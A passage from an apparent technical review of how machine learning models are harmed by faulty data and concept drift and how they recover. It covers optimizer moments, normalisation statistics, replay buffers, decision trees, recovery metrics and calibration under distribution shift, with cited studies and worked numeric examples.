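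Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, simulated gradients that averaged 0.1 and inserted one spike of 10. The first moment took about 50 steps to recover, while the effect on the second moment lasted more than 200. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) shows that t steps after a spike of size M, the remaining effect is proportional to 0.9ᵗM in the first moment and 0.999ᵗM² in the second. The first moment therefore retains 0.5% of the spike's initial effect after 50 steps, while the second retains 82% after 200. A corrupted gradient pushes the parameters the wrong way for a few dozen steps. It also inflates the divisor, which keeps updates too small for hundreds more steps, so clean data correct the error slowly. When Huang and colleagues set such spikes to zero while training a language model with 60 million parameters, the finished model was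 better. Their proposed method instead resets both moments at regular intervals and scales the spikes down.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, measured how a few corrupted gradients affect a model. They kept the training text clean and flipped bits in the graphics processor's matrix multiplications to imitate undetected hardware faults, which isolates the effect of bad gradients on the parameters. In runs of 1,000 steps, they started a fault at step 500 and kept it active for one to nine steps. The final loss was 4.30 after a one-step fault, the same as without a fault, and rose steadily with the fault's length to 4.35 for nine steps. The model also took longer to recover from longer faults.

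In runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers introduced a fault lasting one to five steps about once every hundred steps. The model with 60 million parameters finished with a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50, and the one with 1.3 billion parameters finished with 3.34 instead of 3.26. Fault-free runs had reached those higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps, at least ten times the average length of a fault. When the program detected and repeated the suspicious steps, the loss matched that of the fault-free runs. Real hardware fails far less often, according to the researchers, so the setback per fault is more informative than the total.

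All these runs used gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of the gradient. In a run without it, a single corrupted gradient made the second moment infinite. Dividing an update by infinity gives zero, so the affected parameters stopped changing and training stalled. Clean data cannot repair such a model because it no longer learns.

AdamW also applies weight decay, shrinking every parameter slightly at each step, so old updates fade. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) gives the timescale as 1/(step size × weight decay), and *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) calls this the effective memory length of the updates. Altenbernd and colleagues trained their smallest model with a peak step size of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which gives a timescale of 100,000 steps, ten times their longest run. Yet the loss fell most of the way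 back soon after a fault. Later gradients depend on the model's current errors and can cancel a bad update long before weight decay would erase it, so this timescale is of little use for predicting how quickly accuracy returns.

### Normalisation statistics

Many neural networks rescale their internal quantities by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and they keep running averages of both. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) explains that these statistics are computed directly from the inputs rather than learned, so they need no gradients or labels. Corrupted inputs may therefore contaminate a model even if engineers stop the gradient updates during a fault, because the running averages can keep updating. Some methods for adapting deployed models update these averages deliberately. *Tempora* (2026) describes one such method, AdaBN, which keeps an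 exponential moving average across batches of new inputs. If each new batch gets a tenth of the weight, ten consecutive corrupted batches determine about 65% of the statistics.

A stuck sensor does particular harm here because its readings don't vary. Suppose farm temperatures normally have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the thermometer sticks at the usual average for 20 batches. The running variance falls from 25 to about 3, so the standard deviation falls from 5 to about 1.7. After the repair, a day 5 degrees warmer than average reaches the rest of the network as 2.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1, an extreme value that may never have appeared in training. With these settings, the statistics recover within a few dozen batches. The weights can take longer if they trained on the distorted values before then.

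A more robust statistic limits the damage from a few bad inputs. For example, MedBN, a method mentioned in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), uses the median of a batch instead of the mean. This helps against a handful of malicious images, but a broken camera corrupts every image in the batch, so the median is corrupted too.

Another option is to compute the mean and spread separately for each input, so that nothing carries over once the fault has left the input window. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) tested one such method, RevIN, on four datasets. With drifting or stuck sensors, performance degraded more with RevIN than without it on all four. This is partly because RevIN has lower error on clean data, so the same error during a fault counts as a larger degradation. But with stuck sensors, the absolute error rose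 too. The fault changes the mean and spread used to rescale the whole input window, so even the good readings from before the fault reach the network distorted.

Drift detectors also keep running statistics. If a detector updates these during a fault, it gradually comes to classify the faulty data as normal. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, 2026) therefore update their baseline only with inputs that pass a quality check, and keep flagged inputs out of the detector. Without this filter, corrupted data enter the detector's memory and cause repeated false alarms. Restoring an earlier model doesn't stop the alarms, because the continuing fault contaminates the detector again right after each reset.

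### Replay buffers and decision trees

To limit catastrophic forgetting, many continually trained models use a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the training program mixes with new ones. In a common design, every past example has the same chance of being in the buffer. The 500 bad readings would make up about 4.8% of the buffer at the time of the repair and still 1% of it 39,500 clean readings later. A model that would forget the fault within a few hundred examples without the buffer therefore keeps training on the bad readings for tens of thousands of examples.

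Some buffers favour examples on which the model is getting worse, since it seems to be forgetting them. Wrong labels make this selection unreliable. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) shows that an update that makes the correct class more probable and the wrongly recorded one less probable raises the loss on the mislabelled example. The example then looks forgotten because the model has improved, and replaying it would undo the improvement.

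Cao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ErrorEraser*, compared several continual learning methods on sequences of five tasks, in some of which half the labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, average accuracy on newly learned tasks fell from 77.6% to 58.8% for DERPP, a replay method. It fell less, from 71.2% to 65.1%, for EWC, which stores no examples but penalises changes to parameters that mattered in earlier tasks. This difference fits the expectation that a replay buffer prolongs the harm, but it didn't appear on the other datasets. Both methods lost about ten points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and neither lost more than one on the harder CIFAR-100. Because these averages include the mislabelled tasks themselves, better evidence of an after-effect comes from a separate experiment in which only the first task had wrong labels. Those models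 learned the later, clean tasks less well than models that had started with correct labels.

In a decision tree, a fault can alter the structure itself. A tree sends each example through a series of tests to a leaf, which supplies the prediction. Hoeffding trees, a standard kind for data streams, start small and grow. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) describes how they collect statistics at each leaf and check periodically whether to split the leaf with a new test. They normally split when the best test beats the second best by more than

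ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of examples at the leaf, R the range of the score that ranks the tests, and δ the accepted risk of a wrong choice. With R = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, an advantage of 0.13 is enough after 500 examples. The guarantee assumes that the examples come from an unchanging source. During a fault, a new leaf may see only corrupted data and choose the wrong test with great statistical confidence.

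If the farm's thermometer is stuck, for instance, temperature is useless for predicting frost and the tree may split on humidity instead. *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026) notes that in the best-known algorithm the new leaves start counting from zero. The corrupted counts therefore disappear, but the humidity test stays. After the thermometer is repaired, the basic tree can test temperature only further down, separately in each branch and with fewer examples for each decision. Clean data don't dilute a bad split as they would a bad average. Adaptive versions grow an alternative subtree when a split stops being the best one, and may eventually replace the old subtree with it, so recovery includes the time needed to collect evidence for new splits.

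### Clean training after corrupted training

In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, Pawlak (2025) examined whether enough clean data always repairs a network. He trained an image classifier on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs for varying periods, then trained it for 160 passes on the clean ones, and compared it with a network trained only on clean images. At moderate severity, changes in brightness left no measurable gap in accuracy, blur and fog left a gap of less than two percentage points, and pixelation and random noise left a gap of more than two.

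Much of this lasting damage came from the step size, which shrank by 3% with each pass through the data. After 140 corrupted passes, it was about 1.4% of its initial value, so the clean images could change the parameters only slightly. When Pawlak restored the initial step size at the start of the clean phase, the gap almost closed. This supports the suspicion that the sorting robot coped worse with later changes partly because its step size kept shrinking.

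Losing more information did not always do more damage. In the original experiments that Pawlak built on, replacing the images with pure noise did less lasting harm than blurring them. A camera that fails completely may therefore make predictions worse during the fault than a blurred one would, but leave the parameters in better condition afterwards, because the network can't learn misleading features from images that contain none. Training first on only 2% of the clean images left a larger gap than the image corruptions did. Similarly, a broken pipeline that keeps delivering the same few correct records might do more damage than a noisy one. *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis* (2025) found that its model tolerated mild noise in 20% of the data but struggled when stronger noise affected 40%. Moderate noise slightly reduced forgetting.

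Pawlak corrupted the images at the start of training and trained the networks on the same images many times. A deployed online model has usually trained on clean data for a long time before the fault and sees each example once, so the lasting damage may well be smaller. It may also be harder to find. When Pawlak corrupted the images of only some classes, overall accuracy could remain high after the clean phase, but the network often mistook clean images for members of the affected classes. When half of the classes were affected, the network confused classes in one half with classes in the other, but it did not confuse the always-clean classes with one another.

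## Why accuracy falls and how recovery is measured

The first visible sign of a disruption is usually a fall in measured accuracy. Several causes can produce the same fall, and the right response depends on the cause. Researchers measure recovery in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

### Four causes of a fall

- The old rule no longer fits. When fraudsters change their tricks, even a well-trained model gives wrong answers until it learns the new pattern.
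- Bad data have contaminated the parameters. After the repair of its thermometer, the frost model receives good readings but still applies the threshold it learned from bad ones.
- The model is noisy because it has just discarded old data. It may have the right kind of rule, but it estimates that rule from very few examples.
- Only the mix of cases has changed. The model is as good as before on each kind of case, but a kind on which it often errs has become more common.

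Comparing the live model with a copy saved before the disruption helps to distinguish a changed rule from contaminated parameters. If the saved copy is more accurate on new examples, training during the disruption did harm. If both do badly, the rule has probably changed. This comparison works only when the inputs are sound, because a bad input, such as the reading from a stuck thermometer, causes errors in the saved copy's predictions too.

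In the farm example, if temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the average of 200 independent readings has a typical error of 5/√200, or about 0.35 degrees. A program that reacts to an alarm by keeping only the last 10 readings raises this error to about 1.6 degrees, even if the alarm was false. For larger models the evidence is mixed. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) reports that some researchers found that frequent, redundant rebuilding improves accuracy, while others found that too many rebuilds discard useful knowledge and lower accuracy, even when the detector has correctly recognised a drift. A rebuild discards outdated and useful data together, so its effect presumably depends on how much of the old data still applies.

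### When only the mix of cases changes

Suppose a model screens patients for an illness. Its recall, the share of ill patients that it flags, is 0.60. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears, is 0.95. If π is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill, then

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

Suppose a model detects illness with a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95. When 5% of patients are ill, its accuracy is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 93.3%. If an epidemic raises the share to 30%, accuracy falls to 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95, or 84.5%, although the model is unchanged. Prati and de Faria give the general rule that, with constant recall and specificity, accuracy changes by (recall − specificity) times the change in prevalence. Here that is −0.35 × 0.25, or −8.75 points. A model with higher recall than specificity would seem to improve in the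 same epidemic.

Other scores can move in the opposite direction. In this example, precision, the share of flagged patients who are really ill, rises from 39% to 84%. An engineer could therefore suspect a failure or see a great improvement, depending on whether they watched accuracy or precision.

This calculation assumes that ill patients look the same as before. If the epidemic brings many mild cases, recall may fall. An unchanged model may also not be the best one for the new conditions. The same symptoms now indicate illness more often, as with the coughing patients in the influenza example, so a lower threshold for flagging patients might raise accuracy.

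Prevalence and the model's real performance can also change together. If specificity falls to 0.90 during the epidemic, accuracy falls by 12.25 points, to 81%. Prati and de Faria split such a change into two parts by holding each quantity at its average while the other varies. Here, the change in prevalence accounts for 8.1 points and the loss of specificity for 4.1. For accuracy, the two parts add up exactly to the total change, but for precision the split is only approximate when prevalence changes a lot.

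They recommend tracking recall and specificity separately, updating recall only when an ill patient arrives and specificity only when a healthy one does. An ordinary fading count can mislead when a class becomes rarer. In one of their examples, the recall for a class fell from 0.75 to 0.50 just as the class became rarer, but the fading count still gave 0.625 because most of its cases came from the earlier period. Separate counts avoid this, but they update slowly for rare classes. At 5% prevalence, a memory of 100 ill patients covers about 2,000 patients in all. With more than two classes, the monitor needs a separate record for each true class. All of these scores require true labels, so they have to be estimated when labels are late or missing.

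### Recovery analysis

Recovery is hard to judge on a real stream because researchers rarely know when a drift began or how accurate the learner could have become afterwards. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015) avoid both problems in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams* by constructing a drift from real data.

They start with two stationary streams, A and B, that have the same kinds of inputs and labels. For example, A might contain quality ratings of red wines and B ratings of white wines. Shuffling each stream at random ensures that it has no drift of its own. They then create a mixture, C, which takes its example at time t from A with probability λ(t) and from B otherwise:

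λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀)/w))

The share of examples from A follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w sets its width. Between t₀ − w/2 and t₀ + w/2, the share falls from 88% to 12%. The drift is sudden when w is small and gradual when w is large.

The same learning algorithm trains separately on streams A, B and C, producing three accuracy curves. The curves for A and B normally rise and then level off. The curve for C follows A's at first, drops during the drift, and may then climb to B's level. If it does, the recovery is complete, because the learner is as accurate as if it had trained on B from the start. Shaker and Hüllermeier use test-then-train evaluation, because pausing the learner to test it would leave gaps in training during the drift. They recommend averaging the curves over many random shuffles.

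Two numbers summarise the result. The duration is

duration = (t₂ − t₁) / T

where t₁ is the time at which curve C drops below 95% of curve A, t₂ the time at which it gets back to 95% of curve B, and T the length of the stream. The maximum relative loss is the largest value over time of

(S(t) − S_C(t)) / S(t)

where S_C(t) is the accuracy on C and S(t) is the lower of the accuracies on A and B at that time. Suppose a learner levels off at 95% on A and 90% on B. On a mixture of 10,000 examples, it drops below the limit at example 4,800, sinks to 63%, and is back at example 6,300. Its duration is 0.15 and its maximum relative loss is (0.90 − 0.63)/0.90, or 0.30. The same 1,500 examples would give a duration of only 0.012 in a stream of 125,000, so durations are comparable only between streams of similar length.

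Some of the drop is unavoidable, because during the drift the stream contains examples of both kinds. Shaker and Hüllermeier therefore calculate an accuracy that the best available model is sure to reach. A model trained on A is right on a share α* of the examples from A, and at worst on none of those from B, so its accuracy on the mixture is at least λα*. A model trained on B likewise reaches at least (1 − λ)β*. The best model is at least as good as the better of the two:

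lower bound = max{λα*, (1 − λ)β*}

With α* = 0.95 and β* = 0.90, this bound is lowest when λ is about 0.49, where it equals 46%. An online learner can do worse than the bound because it may not have found either model yet.

For several datasets, Shaker and Hüllermeier made B by copying A and swapping its two labels. Midway through a drift from A to B, each example is equally likely to have its old label or the opposite one, so no model can expect more than 50% accuracy. A drop to 50% at that point therefore doesn't indicate a flaw in the learner.

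### Which learners recovered

The study compared IBLStreams, an instance-based learner, with several learners that build an explicit model. IBLStreams stores past examples and predicts the most common label among those nearest to the new input. For classification, the researchers compared it mainly with an adaptive Hoeffding tree. On two-class problems, they also tested a fuzzy pattern tree, which combines the inputs through a hierarchy of logical and arithmetic operations and keeps slightly altered trees ready as replacements.

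| Dataset | Examples | Classes | Instance-based | Hoeffding tree | Fuzzy pattern tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees (synthetic) | 125,000 | 2 | recovered | recovered after a large drop | recovered with almost no drop |
| Random trees (synthetic) | 125,000 | 5 | recovered | recovered more slowly | not tested |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 2 | recovered quickly | recovered quickly after a drastic drop | did better the more sudden the drift |
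| Breast cancer | 683 | 2 | recovered after a large drop | never recovered | never recovered |
| Page blocks | 5,473 | 5 | recovered | stayed at a very low level | not tested |
| Letters | 20,000 | 26 | recovered | did not recover | not tested |

Both the length of the stream and the number of classes seem to matter. The breast cancer stream was probably too short for a tree to rebuild itself. The letter stream was more than twice as long as the mushroom stream, but it had only about 770 examples per class, compared with about 4,060 in the mushroom stream. More classes also increase the number of examples the Hoeffding formula requires if the tree ranks its tests by information gain. The range R in the formula is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1 for two classes and 4.7 for 26. The required number of examples grows with R², so if a tree needs 500 examples to accept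 a test's advantage with two classes, it needs about 11,000 to accept the same advantage with 26. The advantages may be larger with more classes, which would offset part of this increase.

Most learners eventually recovered on problems with a numerical answer, but the order of the tasks mattered. FLEXFIS, which learns a set of fuzzy rules, failed to recover when a simple function changed to a harder one, although it did recover when the order was reversed. Testing a learner on only one direction of change can therefore be misleading.

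### Removing examples and rebuilding trees

An instance-based learner uses its stored examples as the model, so deleting an outdated example removes all of its influence on later predictions. A decision tree cannot remove an old example this way, because each one has helped to choose the tests and has added to the counts at the leaves. The tree has to grow replacement branches instead.

The drifts in this study were easier for trees in one respect, because swapping two labels leaves every test as useful as before. An attribute that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms still separates the same two groups, so only the predictions at the leaves need to change. But a leaf that has counted 300 benign cases and keeps those counts needs more than 300 malignant ones before its majority changes, and the entire breast cancer stream had 683 examples. When the relevant attributes change as well,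 a tree probably must rebuild even more.

Deleting old examples can also lower accuracy, because predictions based on fewer examples are noisier. After detecting a drift, IBLStreams removes a share of its examples that depends on the error rate, which can leave it with almost none. Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest that this is why its accuracy fell further in faster drifts on the synthetic data with five classes.

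IBLStreams is the researchers' own program and was the only instance-based learner in the comparison. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) provides more recent support from different methods. It tests large pretrained networks that make predictions for a table by using stored rows as context. These networks recovered quickly after an abrupt drift, while ensembles of trees first had to collect enough examples for their tests. SAM-kNN, which also works from stored examples, was the only conventional stream learner that recovered quickly.

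Removing an example's influence from an ordinary neural network is harder, because later updates have built on it. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) tries to approximately remove the influence of the oldest block of data, then trains on the newest. This shortcut loses some accuracy compared with retraining on the whole window, because each approximate removal leaves a small error in the parameters, and these errors can accumulate as the window moves.

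### Depth, duration and total loss

Maximum relative loss measures how deep a drop is, and duration measures how long it lasts. Another measure is the total performance lost over time, which on a graph is the area between the expected and actual curves. If accuracy drops at once and climbs back in a straight line, this area is a triangle, which engineers call the resilience triangle. If accuracy stays low for a while before recovering, the area is a trapezoid.

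Two invented learners, P and Q, show how these measures can rank learners differently. Both start at 95% accuracy and recover at a steady rate after a drop. P falls to 55% and takes 200 examples to recover. Q falls only to 85% but takes 1,200 examples. The number of extra errors is half the depth of the drop times the length of the recovery, so P makes ½ × 0.40 × 200 = 40 extra errors and Q makes ½ × 0.10 × 1,200 = 60.

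| Measure | P | Q | Better learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 40 points | 10 points | Q |
| Examples until full recovery | 200 | 1,200 | P |
| Total loss | 40 extra errors | 60 extra errors | P |
| Examples below 90.25% (95% of the old level) | 176 | 630 | P |
| Examples below 80% | 125 | 0 | Q |

If Q recovered in 600 examples instead of 1,200, it would make only 30 extra errors and have a lower total loss than P, even though its recovery would still take three times as long as P's. Total loss is a suitable measure when every error does about the same harm, as with poorly chosen advertisements. When staff have to take over whenever accuracy is below 80%, the time spent under that threshold matters more.

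Dividing the area under the actual curve by the area under the expected one gives a score that can mislead, because it depends on the length of the period measured. Over 2,000 examples, P scores 97.9% and Q 96.8%. Over 20,000, they score 99.8% and 99.7%, because the long normal period outweighs the disruption. Mean accuracy after a drift has the same weakness, but the comparison is fair when every learner is measured over the same period. *When to Retrain* (2026) used it to compare retraining policies for models that stayed fixed between retrainings. After abrupt drifts in synthetic data, retraining on a regular schedule averaged 70.3% and retraining when a drift detector triggered it averaged 61.4%. The ranking reversed when the drift kept recurring.

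The scoring method also changes the shape of the accuracy curve. Suppose accuracy falls by 40 points for 69 examples and then recovers immediately. A fading average with α = 0.99 falls by only 20 points, and it is still 10 points below normal 69 examples after the recovery. A shorter memory tracks the real drop more closely but adds noise. When the true accuracy is 95%, an average over 20 examples has a standard deviation of about five points.

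Measured recovery time also depends on the target level. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) defines deterioration as the difference in mean performance between equal windows before and after a known drift. Its restoration time ends when the loss first returns to its average from before the drift. If the loss is computed on single examples that are either right or wrong, the first correct answer counts as full restoration, so the loss should be averaged over batches. If the new task is harder, even the best possible learner never returns to the old level. Curve B in recovery analysis, by contrast, adjusts for the difficulty of the new task.

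A drop and its recovery also have no obvious start and end. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* points out that boundaries drawn by hand make the results depend on the analyst. The paper instead trains classifiers to label the stages, using simulated failures of wireless networks. The best of them gave overall resilience measures that were off by less than 1% on other wireless simulations and by 1.65% to 9.56% on simulated storms at an airport, a setting absent from training.

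In a simulation, researchers can obtain the expected curve by running the same system without the disturbance. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) did this in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* with a program that manages a small simulated power grid. The program does not learn during the test, so it recovers only by correcting the effects of its earlier decisions. Under an attack that altered measurements by up to 10%, the deepest drop in reward was 8.54 and the area was 9.75 per 1,000 steps. With a 40% chance of a new random fault at each step, the deepest drop was smaller, at 7.20, but the area was larger, at 145.91. Depth and area ranked the two disturbances in opposite orders. The areas are probably imprecise, because they showed no clear trend as the chance of a new fault rose from 20% to 100% in equal steps. They were about 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78.

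### Recent measurements of recovery

Recovery is often incomplete. *DriftGuard* (2026) tested a system that detects drift in supply-chain forecasts and retrains the models. Before the drift, the error was 4.8% of total demand. A mild drift raised it to 12.6%, and retraining brought it down to 6.9%. A severe drift raised it to 21.7%, and retraining brought it down to 9.8%. The paper describes these as error reductions of 45% and 55%, which makes the recovery from the severe drift sound better, even though the error remained at twice its original level. Retraining removed 73% of the increase in error caused by the mild drift and 70% of the increase caused by the severe one. The paper attributes the remaining error to a lack of informative recent data. But demand may also have become harder to predict, and testing that would require a model trained entirely on the new conditions, like curve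 B.

A model can also recover without learning anything. *Meta-Continual Mobility Forecasting for Proactive Handover Prediction* (2025) tested two models that predict where a phone user will move next. After a sudden turn, the error of a network trained offline rose from 4.90 to 7.85 metres, then fell to 5.48 within 20 steps. The network's parameters were presumably fixed, so its error probably fell because its input, the user's recent path, soon consisted mostly of points from after the turn. The adaptive model's error rose from 4.30 to 6.22 metres and was back to 4.38 after 20 steps. Part of that improvement probably has the same cause, and an experiment needs a frozen model for comparison to show how much comes from learning. The paper gives recovery times of 28 steps for the offline network and 11 for the adaptive model, using a target of 80% of the earlier accuracy. These times are longer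 than the average errors would suggest, perhaps because the average of many recovery times differs from the recovery time of the average error curve.

Recovery time includes the time it takes to detect the problem. *NOMAD* (2025) describes a system that saves computing time by choosing among several models for each event in a stream. When the system started with a wrong estimate of how common each class was, a detector took 150 to 250 events to detect the error, and performance took another 200 to 500 events to return to its best level. During this time, the quality of the answers stayed mostly within permitted limits, but each event took 7.2 to 8.5 milliseconds instead of 5.3, so an accuracy curve alone would have shown little of the disruption.

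Accuracy on new examples can also hide a loss of older skills. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) measures the "stability gap", the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from just before a switch to a new task to the lowest point in the next thousand batches. With a component called rotation, the gap was 1.5 points and accuracy recovered within a few hundred batches. Without it, the gap was about 16 points and accuracy stayed low for the rest of the task. The rival method DER++ kept 6.5 points more accuracy than the proposed system at the lowest point, but was less accurate on incoming examples (97.0% against 97.7%).

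*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) defines recovery time as the number of steps from the start of a drift until the error rate falls below a safety threshold. A brief dip below the threshold would end this count, so the paper also counts every step with an error rate above the threshold, including steps after a relapse. It also records accuracy for the worst-affected group, which can remain low after the average has recovered. If the model is allowed to decline cases, the error rate covers only those it answers. A system can therefore seem to recover by passing difficult cases to people, whereas the sorting robot's autonomy ratio would fall if the robot did the same.

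## Why confidence falls, and when it stays too high

A system that passes difficult cases to people usually selects them by confidence, the probability the model assigns to its top answer. Confidence is available immediately, while measuring accuracy requires labels that arrive later. However, confidence is an imperfect warning of a disruption because it doesn't always fall when accuracy does. A disturbance can lower confidence, raise it or leave it unchanged.

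### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a score from the input and converts it into a probability. In a logistic model with two classes, the conversion is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is the score, in the simplest case the input multiplied by a learned weight. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If a fault halves the input, the score falls to 1 and the probability to 0.73. If a program starts to deliver lengths in feet instead of metres, the input more than triples. Tripling it gives a score of 6 and a probability of 0.998, although the model has received no new evidence. The score measures how far the input lies from the boundary between the two classes, and an absurd input can lie very far from it.

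With more than two classes, most networks use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.67. Halving all three scores lowers this to 0.51, and tripling them raises it to 0.95.

Some faults don't change a model's confidence. If a thermometer sticks at 21.4 degrees, a frost model will predict "no frost" with the same high confidence every night of the winter. In pure concept drift, the inputs look the same as before, so a model's confidence can't change until it trains on new labels.

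### Conflicting examples

Training on a mixture of old and new examples can also lower a model's confidence. For a logistic model trained with logarithmic loss, the gradient with respect to the score is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 1 or 0. The updates therefore balance out when p equals the share of positive labels among similar examples, weighted by how much each example still influences the model. If the two labels have equal weight, p settles at 0.5.

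Suppose that 95% of a certain kind of payment used to be legitimate, and that after an abrupt change only 5% is. A model that tracks this share with a forgetting factor of 0.99 is still 95% confident in "legitimate" right after the change, but is now right only 5% of the time. After 20 new examples its confidence has fallen to 79%, while its accuracy is still 5%. After 69 examples its confidence reaches its lowest point, 50%, and its answer switches to "fraudulent". From then on it is right 95% of the time, but after 138 examples its confidence is still only about 73%. The model is therefore overconfident before the switch and underconfident after it, and its confidence is lowest just as its accuracy recovers.

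### Calibration error

When a model is well calibrated, its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

If 600 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60, the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Because this calculation uses the absolute value of each difference, it doesn't show whether the model is over- or underconfident, so some researchers also report mean confidence minus mean accuracy.

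Low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. In a place where one night in ten is frosty, a model that gave a 10% chance of frost every night would have no calibration error, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone predict which nights will be frosty.

### Calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of methods under shift. They trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on disturbed versions. They distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet in 16 ways, at five intensities. In a set of 37 million online advertisements, they replaced category values with random ones, much as a broken data pipeline might.

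The comparison included three common remedies. Temperature scaling divides all scores by a constant that engineers choose on held-out clean data. Dropout averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median calibration error over the disturbed versions and, after the slash, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

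| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions of photographs but much less well for severe ones, and on the advertisements it was worse than doing nothing. Its constant is fitted to clean data, so it corrects the amount of overconfidence the network had there, and a fault can cause a different amount. Ensembles did best on photographs but had about the same calibration error as a single network on the advertisements. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. When Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of letters to models trained on handwritten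 digits, most methods still gave confident answers.

The problem persists in more recent studies, and in some it is far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers, on satellite and aerial pictures. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its output, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean pictures to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Mean calibration error was below 0.04 on clean pictures but ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 at the fifth level, nearly always because of overconfidence. Clouds cover the whole picture at that level, so perhaps no classifier could have done well, but a well-calibrated one would have had low confidence.

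Tests on clean images were almost no help in choosing an encoder for cloudy ones. The rank correlation between calibration on clean images and calibration at the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Ensembles didn't solve the problem either, seemingly in contrast to the 2019 results. These ensembles consisted of five small classifiers on top of the same encoder, so if the encoder hardly reacts to cloud, all five receive nearly the same misleading input. The 2019 ensembles consisted of ten complete networks, whose predictions can differ more.

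### Whether larger and newer models do better

Newer models are often better calibrated under shift, but size alone does not explain it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve calibration at medium and high intensities of shift. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and larger pretraining datasets tended to improve calibration under shift. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new hospital scanner, a different way of staining tissue or photographs from other places. Models that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and in a further test the researchers traced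 this to the pretraining, not the size. Ensembles of three models improved calibration in both groups. Improving calibration under shift often made it worse on ordinary data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks with three older ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The newer networks were underconfident on the unshifted photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was more accurate than an older network (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). On photographs collected later by the same procedure, calibration error fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

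Part of this apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling out. Suppose a network is 80% confident and 88% accurate. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, the gap between its overall confidence and accuracy disappears, although its confidence didn't respond to the shift. Correcting the initial underconfidence prevents this cancellation. At the strongest distortions, one of the newer networks had a calibration error 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

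The advantage also depends on the kind of data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and distorted those photographs, calibration error rose with the error rate for both old and new designs. In the satellite study, encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images did worse than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. On the two datasets where all encoders received the same colour channels, both groups had a calibration error of about 0.02 on clean pictures, but at the third level of cloud it was 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that pretraining on satellite images rewards features that stay the same when a picture gets worse, which also keeps confidence the same. Their evidence is only correlational.

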